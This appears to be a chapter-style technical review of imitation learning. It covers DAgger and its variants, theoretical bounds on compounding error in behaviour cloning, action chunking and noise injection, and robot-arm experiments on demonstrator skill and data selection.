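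### DAgger line by line

DAgger keeps a single policy and accumulates data instead:

1. The expert plays, and the computer trains a policy on the recording. This is ordinary cloning.
2. That policy plays the game while the computer records the situations it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action the expert would have taken. The game does not carry out these actions.
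4. The computer adds the labelled situations to all the earlier data.
5. The computer trains a new policy on the whole collection, and the process returns to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the developer keeps whichever policy does best in validation runs.

If the policy lets the kart drift to the left edge of the track, step 2 records the view from there, and in step 3 the expert steers right. Training on that example makes the next policy more likely to steer back. It may then overshoot to the right, in which case the expert labels those views in the next round. Keeping the old data in step 4 stops the new policy from forgetting how to drive down the middle, much as Pomerleau's buffer stopped ALVINN from forgetting curves. Step 5 uses the same supervised learning as cloning, but the data now includes situations the policy reached itself.

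By the end of the Super Tux Kart experiment, the expert had labelled about 20,000 decisions, all but the first 1,000 or so from the learner's driving. Bagnell notes that the clone had the same number of expert labels, so the gain came from choosing better situations to label.

Developers can also let the expert make some of the decisions during step 2. In Mario, the policy reached 3,030 units when the expert made half the decisions in the second round, a quarter in the third and so on, compared with 2,980 when the learner played alone from the second round. Ross and colleagues suspect that the learner playing alone spent much of the early rounds stuck in one place, which filled the dataset with near-identical examples. But too much help slowed learning. When the expert's share shrank by only a tenth each round, the policy was still improving after 20 rounds.

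### Recoverability

DAgger's guarantee replaces eT² with

extra cost ≤ u × T × e

plus a small constant. The error rate e now refers to situations from the learner's own runs. The new quantity u measures recoverability. Take any situation the learner reaches, let it choose one wrong action, and let the expert play the rest of the task. The extra cost compared with the expert playing from that same situation is at most u. A small u means that the expert can put almost any single mistake right.

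We can derive the bound by starting with the expert playing all T steps and handing them to the learner one at a time, beginning with the first. Each handover changes the cost only if the learner disagrees with the expert at that step, which happens with probability e on average. The expert plays all later steps, so a disagreement adds at most u. After T handovers, the learner plays the whole task, and the total added cost is at most u × T × e.

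Suppose a driver loses three steps bringing a badly steered kart back into line. With e = 0.001 and T = 1,000, DAgger's bound is 3, compared with 1,000 for cloning. But if the kart falls off the track and nobody puts it back, one wrong turn near the edge can lose all the remaining steps, so u can be as large as T, and u × T × e becomes eT² again. DAgger's bound is then no better than cloning's, because the expert's labels can't help once the kart is falling. DAgger may still help in practice if those labels teach the learner to steer away before it reaches the edge.

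Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) argue in *How to Guide Your Learner* that tasks with serious risks often violate the assumption that u is small, which requires every wrong action to do little harm. DAgger's labels also don't indicate how serious each mistake is. Bagnell describes an extension that replaces the expert's preferred action with an estimate of how hard it would be for the expert to recover from each alternative, although collecting those estimates can take far more data and computation.

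The other quantity in the bound, e, can also be larger for DAgger than for cloning. Matching the expert both in the middle of the track and at its edges is harder than matching it only in the middle, and a simple network might fail to do both. Bagnell describes the guarantee as meaning that either the growing dataset becomes too hard for the learner to fit, or one of the policies along the way will do well.

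The theory calls for more rounds than the experiments used. For the guarantee to hold with unlimited data in each round, the number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to u × T. For the main result, which allows just a few runs per round, it must grow with the square of u × T. Super Tux Kart took 15 rounds for a lap of 1,000 decisions. The proof also relies on strong convexity, a property of the loss that simple linear models can have but neural networks generally don't. Bagnell reports that DAgger tends to work well without it.

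DAgger can't supply information that the learner's input lacks. In another experiment Bagnell describes, a controller learned to fly through dense forest nearly as well as a human pilot, using the current camera image. In many of its remaining crashes, it dodged a tree, the tree left the camera's view, and it flew sideways into that tree while avoiding the next one. An expert might label that moment "don't go left", but nothing in the image shows why. Bagnell thinks memory is the best hope for a remedy.

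### What the expert has to put up with

DAgger needs an expert available throughout training, while cloning can use old recordings. The Mario planner could label 100,000 situations, a task a person would find tedious. This is one reason the method is easiest to use when another program can act as the expert, as in later work that corrects language models on text they generated.

People also give worse labels when they aren't in control. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that a driver normally turns the wheel, watches the car respond and adjusts. In plain DAgger, turning the wheel doesn't affect the car. If the computer switches control between the person and the learner, the car seems to respond late, and people tend to overcorrect. In the paper's driving simulations, DAgger's policies became unstable in later rounds, when the learner had control more of the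 time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that worse labels were the cause, but did not test this separately.

Step 2 of the algorithm also runs bad policies, which is harmless when a kart falls off a track in a video game but can kill somebody when a real car leaves the road. In *DART*, Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) measured how badly such policies perform on Humanoid, a task in which a simulated body has to walk forward without falling. The policies that DAgger ran during training earned over 80% less reward than the expert. Retraining after every demonstration also took a lot of computing time. Retraining less often saved time but made the final Humanoid policy much worse.

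### Taking the wheel

Kelly and colleagues addressed this with human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), which lets the person decide when to take over. The learner drives until the person thinks it has entered an unsafe situation. The person then takes full control of the car, steers back to safety, and returns control with a button. The computer adds only these recoveries to the training data, so every label comes from someone who could feel the car respond.

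Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car, which had to weave between simulated parked cars on a two-lane road with a safety driver on board. All three methods started from a clone trained on 10,000 expert labels and then collected more. Over roughly a kilometre of test driving, the policy trained with further cloning had one collision and left the road six times. DAgger's policy had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. Kelly and colleagues caution that the test was too small to be conclusive, and one collision against none is weak evidence. The difference in road departures between cloning and the two interactive methods is somewhat stronger evidence. HG-DAgger also requires a person who can spot danger and react in time, which rules it out for very fast tasks.

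Liu and colleagues provide a bound for this kind of takeover. Suppose the expert steps in whenever the learner's action would cost at least p more than the expert's, and that this happens on a fraction d of the steps. The extra cost is then at most

pT + d × eT²

where e is the error rate on the situations in which the expert stepped in. With p = 0 and the expert in control throughout, d is 1 and the formula gives the cloning bound. If p = 0.01 and the expert steps in on 2% of the steps, the bound for e = 0.001 and T = 1,000 is 10 + 20 = 30, instead of 1,000. A human supervisor can only guess at p, though, and Liu and colleagues consider people's timing too erratic to rely on. Their own method uses a computed criterion to decide when the expert should take over.

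### Shaking the expert's hand

DART (disturbances for augmenting robot trajectories) adds random noise to the controls while the expert demonstrates, which pushes the robot slightly off course. The expert has to correct for this to complete the task, so the recording includes recoveries. Training is then ordinary cloning, and a half-trained policy never has to control the robot during data collection.

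The amount of noise matters because the aim is to push the expert into situations that the learner will later reach by mistake. DART trains a policy on some initial demonstrations and compares the policy's actions with the expert's in recorded situations. It then adds more noise in the directions where the policy tends to err more. The developer can scale the noise up to allow for the larger errors expected when the robot acts alone. On Humanoid, DART matched DAgger's final performance in about a third of the computing time, and the noise reduced the expert's reward during collection by only 5%.

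Laskey and colleagues also had four people teach a robot to reach a mustard bottle in a cupboard by pushing other groceries out of the way. Each policy trained on 40 demonstrations, the first ten without noise. The robot succeeded in 79% of trials when the other 30 demonstrations had noise and 49% when they didn't. Doubling the scale of the noise reduced success to 72%, perhaps because the people found it harder to demonstrate well. DART's theoretical argument assumes noise doesn't change how the expert behaves, and Laskey and colleagues acknowledge this may not hold for people.

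## A simulated walker and the question of whether errors grow with task length

The quadratic bound of 2010 describes a worst case, so it doesn't show how fast a clone's losses grow on an ordinary task. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) measured this by cloning trained agents over runs of different lengths. In two of its tasks, the clone did not fall further behind the original agent as the runs got longer.

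### Cloning over 50 to 500 steps

Walker2d is a simulated figure that learns to walk to the right. At each step the policy receives 17 numbers describing the body and sends six numbers to the joints. The policy is rewarded for moving forward and staying upright, and penalized for using excessive force. The demonstrator was a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning for 500,000 steps. The second task was BeamRider, an Atari game with nine possible actions, in which the player scores by destroying enemies. Its demonstrator was also a trained agent.

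Foster and colleagues recorded runs of 50 to 500 steps and trained clones that had the demonstrator's network design but started from fresh random weights. Agents of this kind normally sample their actions from a distribution, but the team removed the randomness by always taking the average action in Walker2d and the most probable one in BeamRider. They also rescaled the rewards so that the demonstrator's average total was about the same at every length.

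Foster and colleagues measured failure by regret, the demonstrator's average reward minus the clone's. On the rescaled rewards, the 2010 bound would allow regret to rise tenfold between 50 and 500 steps. For a given number of recorded runs, however, regret stayed about the same in Walker2d and fell slightly in BeamRider. Constant regret on this scale still means that the unscaled loss grows in proportion to run length. They suspect that regret fell in BeamRider because longer runs contain more data. A hundred runs of 500 steps supply 50,000 decisions, compared with 5,000 from a hundred runs of 50 steps.

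In their text-generation task, a small language model had to complete a string of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order. After "([", for example, "])" is correct and ")]" is not. The demonstrator was a model trained from scratch on this task, and the clone earned 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. The result was less favourable here, because regret rose with the number of brackets left to write.

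Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task getting harder rather than to compounding error. Longer strings need a more complicated policy, which is harder to learn from the same number of examples. They multiplied the sizes of the demonstrator's weight matrices, a rough measure of a network's complexity, and found that the product grew with length. In a fourth task, where a car changes lanes to avoid obstacles, both the product and the regret grew only mildly. The explanation fits both tasks, but the evidence is a correlation with an indirect measure of complexity.

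### Counting runs instead of steps

The 2010 analysis starts from the clone's error rate per step, while Foster and colleagues consider q, the fraction of runs in which the clone would disagree with the demonstrator at least once. If the demonstrator is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same situation, a simplified version of their argument has two parts.

The first step links q to regret. Until the first disagreement, the clone and the demonstrator meet the same situations, so q is the same whichever of them is in control. A run without a disagreement earns exactly what the demonstrator would have earned. A run with one can lose at most R, the largest total reward available in a run. Therefore

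regret ≤ R × q

The second step asks how large q can be after training on n recorded runs. Suppose training chooses from a list of candidate policies, Π, that includes the demonstrator's own policy. A candidate that disagrees with the demonstrator in a fraction q of runs has a probability of (1 − q)ⁿ, or at most e^(−qn), of matching all n recordings. If the list has |Π| candidates, the probability that any candidate this bad survives is at most |Π| × e^(−qn). That probability becomes small once q is somewhat larger than log|Π|/n, so regret is of order

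R log|Π| / n

With a million candidates and 1,000 recorded runs, we can be 95% confident that q is at most log(1,000,000/0.05)/1,000, or 1.7%. If R is 1, the clone loses at most 0.017 per run on average, whether a run has 50 steps or 500. If the reward for each step can be as high as 1, then R equals T, and the limit is 8.4 for 500 steps and 16.8 for 1,000. This limit grows linearly with the number of steps, as DAgger's does when the demonstrator can easily correct single mistakes.

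The 2010 bound is still correct. It takes the error rate per step as given, whereas the new analysis derives the error from the amount of data. If 1.7% of 500-step runs contain a mistake and most of those mistakes are isolated, the error rate per step is about 0.003%.

The simplified argument assumes a policy that fits every recorded decision. Log loss, the usual cloning loss, gives a bound of the same order even when training stops slightly short of the best fit. If training instead minimizes the number of wrong actions, a small training error can bring back the extra factor of T. A neural network's weights can also take infinitely many values, so the bound needs a substitute for |Π|. For simple linear policies with d shared weights, d roughly replaces log|Π|.

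Foster and colleagues also checked whether the loss on held-out recordings predicted the clone's reward during one Walker2d training run. The log loss tracked the reward closely. With squared error, some versions of the clone had nearly the same held-out loss but earned different rewards. The choice of loss may therefore affect how well prediction error indicates performance.

### One policy for every step

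An earlier result seemed to rule out linear growth. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, studied tasks with a finite number of situations, |S|, in which the expert may follow a different rule at every step. They proved that for any learning method there is a task on which its expected regret is at least of order

|S| × T² / n

This holds even for methods such as DAgger that can query the expert during training. In n runs, the learner won't see some situations, and what it learned elsewhere doesn't help in them. It has to guess, and in the worst tasks one bad guess ruins the rest of the run. Plain cloning achieves the same order of regret, so no method improves on it by this standard.

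The two results differ in how much the learner can carry over from one step to the next. Suppose it has 1,000 candidate rules. If it uses a single rule throughout, log|Π| is 6.9. If it chooses a separate rule for each of 500 steps, there are 1,000⁵⁰⁰ combinations, and log|Π| is 500 × 6.9, or about 3,450. This extra factor of T, here 500, restores quadratic growth when reward accrues at every step. Nearly all practical imitation learners avoid this because they are networks that use the same weights at every step.

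DAgger can still help when each step has its own rule, provided that single mistakes can be corrected with little loss. Foster and colleagues show that it has no general advantage when all steps share a policy. They construct a task with two candidate policies, in which any one mistake adds at most 1 to the regret, and prove that no method can guarantee regret of a smaller order than T/n, even with access to the expert.

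The good result for cloning also depends on the demonstrator being deterministic. For one that acts at random, regret includes a further term of order

√(σ² log|Π| / n)

where σ² measures how much the demonstrator's random choices change the reward it can expect. If it passes a tree on the left or the right at random and both ways are equally good, that choice adds nothing to σ². When the choices matter a great deal, keeping the total loss below a fixed amount can take a number of demonstrations proportional to T², instead of T. Questioning the expert doesn't remove this growth in the worst case. The requirement falls back to T if no single action can change the expected reward by more than a fixed amount.

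A learner that cannot represent the demonstrator's policy faces a different problem. If even the best candidate disagrees with the demonstrator on a fraction a of steps, the guarantee for counting wrong actions becomes

R × T × (log|Π| / n + a)

More demonstrations shrink the first term in the brackets but leave a unchanged. A second factor of T therefore returns, and with reward at every step the loss can again grow quadratically. Log loss keeps its better guarantee only under the stricter condition that some candidate comes close to the demonstrator's distribution over whole runs.

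This helps explain why cloning did badly in Super Tux Kart and Super Mario Bros. The learners almost certainly could not reproduce their experts' choices exactly, so neither game met the conditions for linear growth.

### When a small error multiplies

Walker2d's actions are continuous, meaning each joint command can take any value in a range. A clone may come very close to the demonstrator's command but will almost never match it exactly. The effect of the remaining error depends on whether it shrinks or grows from one step to the next.

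Suppose a policy adds an error of 0.01 at every step, and the system multiplies the deviation it already had by a factor m:

next deviation = m × current deviation + 0.01

| Steps | m = 0.9 | m = 1 | m = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 25 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1,378 |

With m = 0.9, the deviation never exceeds 0.1, because at that size the system removes as much deviation as the policy adds. With m = 1.1, the deviation grows exponentially.

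Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a stable system, one in which disturbances die out by themselves, does not always belong in the first column. Their proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations but need opposite corrections. The version below puts numbers into their formulas.

The state of each system is a pair of numbers, x and y, both of which should be zero. The expert adds a correction to x at each step:

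| | Next x without control | Expert's correction to x |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 1.2x + 0.3y | −1.2x − 0.3y |
| System B | −0.95x + 0.3y | +0.95x − 0.3y |

Without control, both systems settle to zero. System A does so because y responds to x and pulls it back. With the expert in control, x goes to zero in a single step. If every demonstration starts with x = 0, the expert keeps it there, and the recordings from both systems show only the correction −0.3y. They contain no information about what to do when x is not zero.

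The clone learns the −0.3y correctly, which cancels the pull that had kept system A stable. It also has to respond to x, because its own small errors will move x away from zero. If it adds a correction of c times x, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.2 + c in system A and by −0.95 + c in system B. The expert's choice for A, c = −1.2, gives a factor of −2.15 in B. The best compromise, c = −0.125, gives 1.075 in A and −1.075 in B, so the deviation doubles in size about every ten steps in either system. For any value of c, the deviation grows in at least one of the two systems.

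The full proof adds a first step in which the learner must approximate a curved function from examples, which creates the initial error. In the resulting tasks, the clone's loss when it acts can exceed its error on the demonstrations by a factor of order 1.05^T, up to a ceiling, where T is the number of steps. That factor is about 11 at 50 steps and 130 at 100. The result covers every method that learns from fixed recordings and returns what Simchowitz and colleagues call a simple policy. Such a policy responds smoothly to the current state and has no memory, and any random noise it adds is of the same kind everywhere. They also show that if the system is unstable without the expert, exponential growth can be unavoidable for every type of policy.

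Foster and colleagues' argument can't rule out this outcome because it depends on exact agreement. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of learning a smooth curve from n noiseless points. The average error can fall in proportion to 1/n, yet the chance of predicting a new value exactly remains zero. With continuous actions, q is therefore 1, and the bound R × q is simply R, the most the clone could lose anyway. Rounding the actions to a finite set doesn't help, since the rounding errors can also multiply.

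In a simulation of one such hard system, an ordinary clone's validation loss fell during training while its control of the system got worse. Random actions did better than all the trained policies because the system settles by itself unless a policy applies the wrong feedback.

### Several actions at once

Many robot-learning systems use action chunking, in which the policy observes the state, predicts several actions, and carries out some or all of them before observing again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues explain in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) why this can prevent errors from growing exponentially. While the robot carries out a chunk, the policy doesn't respond to its own drift, so it cannot make the drift worse. If the system is stable by itself, the drift shrinks during that time.

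For example, suppose each new look at the state leads to a bad correction that triples the deviation, and each step without looking reduces it by a tenth. Eleven steps without looking multiply the deviation by 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31. The whole cycle multiplies it by 3 × 0.9¹¹, or about 0.94, so the deviation shrinks. A correction ten times as harmful would need about 22 more steps, because the number of steps required grows only with the logarithm of the harm.

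Zhang and colleagues prove that, with long enough chunks, the policy's error when it acts is at most a constant times its error on the demonstrations, and the constant doesn't depend on the task length T. The guarantee assumes that the policy would be stable in the model of the system implied by its own predictions, which ordinary training doesn't ensure.

Their experiments support the explanation. In a difficult simulated task where a robot hangs up a tool, carrying out slightly longer chunks of actions greatly improved the success rate. Predicting a long sequence and using only its first action did not have the same effect. The policy chose positions for the robot's hand, and a fast low-level controller moved the hand there, which made the system stable. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running body without such a controller, chunking made performance much worse.

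Other departures from a simple policy can help. Suppose a controller knows the size of the correction but not its sign. If it picks the sign at random at each step, it has a one-in-two chance each time of bringing the deviation to zero, so the chance of success within ten steps is 99.9%. In the remaining cases the deviation may be very large. Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that this flexibility may be one reason why diffusion policies, which can represent several distinct actions in the same situation, work well on robots. *Why Continuous Behavioral Cloning Fails Exponentially*, a blog post on their result, notes that robotics researchers adopted chunking and diffusion policies before this theory existed.

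### Demonstrations with noise

For systems that are unstable by themselves, Zhang and colleagues change the data instead of the policy, by adding random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations. In the two-system example, one small push away from x = 0 would reveal whether the expert corrects with −1.2x or +0.95x.

Unlike DART, which adjusts its noise to the learner's errors, Zhang and colleagues' method uses noise of a fixed size, equal in all directions, and collects the data once. Two details matter:

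- The computer records the action the expert intended, without the noise. On HalfCheetah, training on the noisy actions was catastrophic at a noise level where training on the intended ones improved performance.
- Some demonstrations stay free of noise. Noise pushes the system away from the expert's normal path, so a policy trained only on disturbed runs may imitate the expert poorly on that path.

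If the expert can stabilise the system, and the expert and system both behave smoothly, the clone's error when it acts is at most of order T times its error on the mixed data. This method performed about as well as DAgger and DART on HalfCheetah and was more reliable than either on Humanoid. Zhang and colleagues caution that random disturbances may be unsuitable for robots doing delicate work. Their analysis also leaves open how much it would help to question the expert repeatedly.

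### Why the walker did not fall behind

The theorems have different results partly because they assume different tasks. The table shows how task length affects the loss when every step can add reward or cost.

| Result | Main assumptions | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|
| Rajaraman and colleagues | finite situations, a separate rule for each step, mistakes may be irreparable | T² in the worst case |
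| Foster and colleagues | one shared policy, deterministic demonstrator that the learner can match exactly | T |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | continuous actions, simple policy, stable system | at least 1.05^T in the worst case, up to a ceiling |
| Zhang and colleagues, chunking | continuous actions, system stable by itself | no extra factor of T |
| Zhang and colleagues, noise | continuous actions, expert stabilises the system | extra factor of at most order T |

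BeamRider has nine actions and a deterministic demonstrator, so it fits the assumptions in the second row. Walker2d doesn't fit them as well. Its clone cannot match six continuous joint commands exactly, so the argument about exact agreement doesn't explain the clone's good result.

The exponential theorem doesn't contradict that result either, because it shows only that some continuous tasks are hard. The most likely explanation is that the clone's responses made deviations shrink, as in the m = 0.9 column. The demonstrator had learned to walk while taking partly random actions, so it had practised recovering from small stumbles. Its recorded runs may also have varied enough to include some recoveries. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning avoids exponential error growth when the demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's usual path and the expert stabilises the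 system.

The reward may also have helped. A clone that steps with its left foot when the demonstrator would have used its right has deviated a long way, but it loses little reward if it keeps walking. These explanations are inferences, since Foster and colleagues measured reward, not how deviations grew. A direct test would push the clone slightly off its path and measure whether the gap closes. The Walker2d result may not generalise to all simulated bodies, because cloning in HalfCheetah improved substantially once the demonstrations included noise.

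### When expert labels are worth paying for

If a shared policy can match the expert, weaker dependence on task length is no longer a general reason to collect interactive labels, but Foster and colleagues identify other reasons. In one of their examples, the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but a simple second action can correct any first action. A clone must learn the pattern, because the recordings don't show how to continue from the situations its own first action may lead to. DAgger can ignore the pattern and learn the correction in a few runs. In another example, the expert never visits a situation that would reveal which policy it follows. A learner that deliberately goes there and asks for a label can identify the policy almost immediately, while cloning and ordinary DAgger cannot. Foster and colleagues call these examples somewhat contrived.

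*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) develops the first idea into a general result. The result concerns learners that cannot represent the expert's policy but can represent its value function, which gives the total reward expected after each action if the expert then takes over. For example, a driver might choose between two equally fast lanes according to a habit that depends on hundreds of details. The choice is hard to predict, but the value function is simple because both lanes are equally good.

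Their algorithm, OVI, trains the policy one step at a time, starting with the first. It runs the policy learned so far to reach the next step, and the expert says what it would do there. Without observing the reward, OVI then looks for a policy that does about as well as the expert's choices according to every value function the learner can represent. The number of labels it needs depends on the complexity of the value functions, not on that of the expert's policy. Viano and colleagues prove that no method using only recordings can achieve this in general. However, the number of labels required for the guarantee grows with the fifth power of T, even when the total reward stays fixed.

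In simulated control tasks, OVI did well with far fewer labels than that. The expert network had hidden layers 64 units wide, and the learners were often narrower. The methods that use recordings received ten expert runs, and the interactive methods received ten rounds of labels. Across 50 repetitions, OVI outperformed cloning, DAgger and a value-based method that used only recordings. Its advantage was greatest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

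A learner may also be unable to copy an expert because the expert has more information. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) compares several experts that solve planning problems with uncertain outcomes. DAgger-style labelling reduced the average cost for every expert and helped most with the one that had full information. For another expert, it more than doubled the training time.

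## Robot arms taught by people of unequal skill

The theory so far measures a clone against its demonstrator, so a clone that perfectly copies a clumsy demonstrator counts as a complete success. Whether the clone can do the task depends on the demonstrations. Robot arms are a good example, because they usually learn from people who steer them by remote control, and some of those people are much more skilled than others.

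### Copying a mixture of good and bad choices

Because the cloning loss treats every recorded action as correct, a clone repeats its demonstrators' mistakes about as often as they made them. Suppose 20% of their choices in each situation are wrong, a task needs ten right choices in a row, and the policy samples each choice from its learned probabilities. Its chance of getting all ten right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If 10% of the choices in the data are wrong, the chance is 35%, and if 1% are wrong, it is 90%. The clone fails this often even if it imitates perfectly and never meets an unfamiliar situation.

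A policy that always takes its most probable action avoids these lapses, except at difficult moments where most of the demonstrators make the wrong choice.

The 11% figure is also based on the assumption that every demonstrator errs occasionally. If instead one demonstrator in five always chose wrongly and the other four never did, a policy that remembers its earlier choices could imitate one person throughout a run and get all ten choices right 80% of the time. A policy without memory samples each choice independently, so it would still get all ten right only 11% of the time.

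### Averaging two good choices into a bad one

Good demonstrations can also produce a bad policy if they disagree. Suppose half the demonstrators pass an obstacle one metre to the left and half pass it one metre to the right. Many clones output a single action and minimise the squared distance between it and the recorded one. If the policy aims for a position x metres to the right of the obstacle's centre, its average loss is

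½(x − 1)² + ½(x + 1)² = x² + 1

The loss is lowest at x = 0, so the policy drives into the obstacle. Choosing either side would have raised the loss from 1 to 2.

The University of Washington's *Imitation Learning* lecture slides stress that a larger network doesn't solve this, because the problem is the kind of distribution the policy can output. One remedy is a mixture of bell curves, which can have one on each side of the obstacle. Another is to divide the range of each command into bins and give each bin a probability. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into an action, so different starting numbers can lead left or right. Any of these policies might still start left and then switch to the right. Action chunking makes this less likely by committing the robot to several steps at a time.

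A richer output distribution, such as a mixture, keeps the policy from averaging the demonstrated paths into one that nobody took, but it doesn't make the policy favour good choices over bad ones. If a fifth of the demonstrators hit the obstacle, a policy with a well-fitted mixture also hits it in a fifth of its runs.

### Six operators with smartphones

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) measured how much the demonstrators' skill matters. Its datasets and code, known as robomimic, have become a common benchmark. The demonstrators, some of them thousands of miles from the server, controlled simulated robot arms with their phones while watching a video stream.

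For most tasks, one experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations. Six operators then recorded 50 each for a mixed set of 300. Two of the six were experienced (the "better" group), two were adequate ("okay") and two were inexperienced ("worse"). The tasks were:

- Lift: pick up a small cube.
- Can: move a drink can from one bin to another.
- Square: pick up a square nut and place it on a rod.
- Transport: use two arms to fetch a hammer, hand it over and put it in a bin. Pairs of operators demonstrated this one.
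- Tool Hang: assemble a frame with a hook and hang a wrench on it.

Mandlekar and colleagues trained a plain clone, which chooses an action from the current situation, and BC-RNN, a clone whose recurrent network carries information from one step to the next. The table gives success rates for policies that received the exact positions of the objects.

| Task | Plain clone, skilled data | Plain clone, mixed data | Clone with memory, skilled data | Clone with memory, mixed data |
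|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Can | 95.3% | 86.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Square | 78.7% | 52.7% | 84.0% | 78.0% |
| Transport | 17.3% | 11.3% | 71.3% | 65.3% |
| Tool Hang | 29.3% | no data | 19.3% | no data |

On Square, the plain clone lost 26 percentage points when it learned from the mixed set, even though that set was larger. The clone with memory lost only six. Mandlekar and colleagues point out that people don't act only on what they see at that moment, so a policy without memory lacks some of the information behind their choices. Memory may also let the policy keep to one operator's style, as in the example of the demonstrator who always errs, but the experiment didn't test this. The plain clone did better on Tool Hang in this comparison, but when the policies were given camera images instead of exact positions, the clone with memory succeeded 67.3% of the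 time and the plain clone 20.0%.

These figures probably overstate what a developer without a good simulator could achieve, because the team tested saved versions of each policy in simulation throughout training and reported the best one. When they chose the version with the lowest validation loss, or the last one, success was between 10% and 100% lower in relative terms. Without a good simulator, a developer would have to use a method like these. As with the driving policies, prediction error on recordings was a poor guide to performance.

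The team also trained clones with memory on a real arm, using 200 demonstrations per task, and tested the final version for each task 30 times. The clones succeeded in 96.7% of trials on Lift, 73.3% on Can and 3.3% on Tool Hang. A single operator recorded all the real demonstrations, so the study's evidence on unequal skill comes entirely from simulation.

### Leaving out the weaker operators

Mandlekar and colleagues then trained on subsets of the mixed data. The results for Square show the effect of dropping the weaker operators.

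| Operators | Demonstrations | Plain clone | Clone with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 300 | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| Better and okay | 200 | 56.7% | 74.0% |
| Better only | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Better and worse | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| Okay only | 100 | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Worse only | 100 | 22.0% | 39.3% |

With the number of demonstrations held at 100, operator skill made a large difference to both clones. When the weaker operators were progressively dropped, which also shrank the dataset, the plain clone improved slightly, by no more than the spread between training runs, and the clone with memory got steadily worse.

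Trained on 100 demonstrations from the better operators, the clone with memory had a success rate of 66.0%. Adding 100 demonstrations from the worse operators raised this to 73.3%, and adding 100 from the okay operators instead raised it to 74.0%, so the skill of the extra demonstrators hardly mattered. It mattered a good deal for the plain clone, since adding the worse operators' demonstrations cut its success rate from 58.7% to 46.7%.

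The loss is an average over recorded decisions, so slow operators also influence it more than their number of demonstrations suggests. A demonstration of Square took the better operators 185 steps on average and the worse operators 357. With equal numbers of demonstrations from each group, about two-thirds of the decisions come from the worse operators. Giving each demonstration the same total weight would remove this imbalance, but the demonstrations would still contain mistakes.

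On the Can task, the plain behavioural clone did best when trained without the two worst operators' demonstrations. It succeeded 90.7% of the time, compared with 86.0% when trained on all six operators and 83.3% when trained on only the two best. How much data to discard therefore depends on the task and the policy as well as the operators.

Filtering helps much more clearly when the data includes outright failures. In one test, an experienced operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions on Can. In one the robot put the can in the right bin, and in the other it picked the can up and tossed it out of reach. Trained on both kinds, the plain clone succeeded 64.0% of the time and the clone with memory 70.0%. Trained on 100 good demonstrations alone, the clone with memory was nearly perfect.

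Two standard offline reinforcement learning algorithms, BCQ and CQL, had success rates of only 44.7% and 6.0%, even though they learn from fixed recordings that include rewards, which should help them separate the throws from the placements. The difficulty seems to lie in human data, because BCQ had easily beaten plain cloning on Lift, 91.3% to 65.3%, when the recordings came from a partly trained program. IRIS, which combines learned values with memory, reached 75.3%. In 2021, marking which demonstrations had failed was not enough by itself, because the common algorithms used the marks poorly.

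### Skill, consistency and coverage

"Good data" can mean three things. A skilled demonstrator completes the task quickly and with few mistakes. A consistent one does the same thing whenever the same situation arises. Data with good coverage includes the situations the policy will encounter when it acts.

Robomimic's results don't fully separate the effects of skill and consistency. On Square, 200 demonstrations from the single experienced operator gave success rates of 78.7% and 84.0% for the two clones. The same number from the better and okay operators together gave 56.7% and 74.0%. The single operator averaged 151 steps, faster than even the better pair, but was also one person with one set of habits. Separating the two effects would require comparing data from several equally skilled people who use different methods with the same amount of data from one of them.

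An operator's skill doesn't determine how easy their demonstrations are to clone. An operator who always takes the same unnecessary detour teaches a slow method that is easy to learn, while two experts who pass an obstacle on opposite sides can make a clone fail if it averages their actions. Flawless demonstrations can also leave gaps in coverage because they don't show how to recover from mistakes, as Pomerleau found with his van. An inexperienced operator who misses a grasp and tries again records a recovery, but also records the miss, and cloning copies both. A developer would want to keep only the recovery, which isn't possible when selecting whole demonstrations or whole people.

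### Scoring demonstrations by their effect on the policy

Recent methods choose between individual demonstrations instead of operators. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, consider datasets in which every demonstration succeeds, and estimate how the policy's performance would change if one of them counted slightly more in training. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a clone on all the demonstrations.
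2. Let it attempt the task several times, and give each run an outcome of +1 for success or −1 for failure.
3. For every action the clone took in those runs, estimate how much each demonstration raised or lowered the probability of that action.
4. Add up these influences within each run, multiply the sum by the run's outcome, and average over the runs.

Retraining the policy without each demonstration in turn would make the third step far too slow. Influence functions, an established statistical tool, approximate the effect of each removal from how the loss changes when the network's weights change slightly.

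Suppose one run succeeds and another fails. If demonstration A has a total influence of 3 on the actions in the successful run and 1 on those in the failed one, its score is (3 − 1)/2 = 1. If B has influences of 1 and 4, its score is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. The full formula also divides by the length of the task. B mostly made the actions in the failed run more likely, so it is the one to remove.

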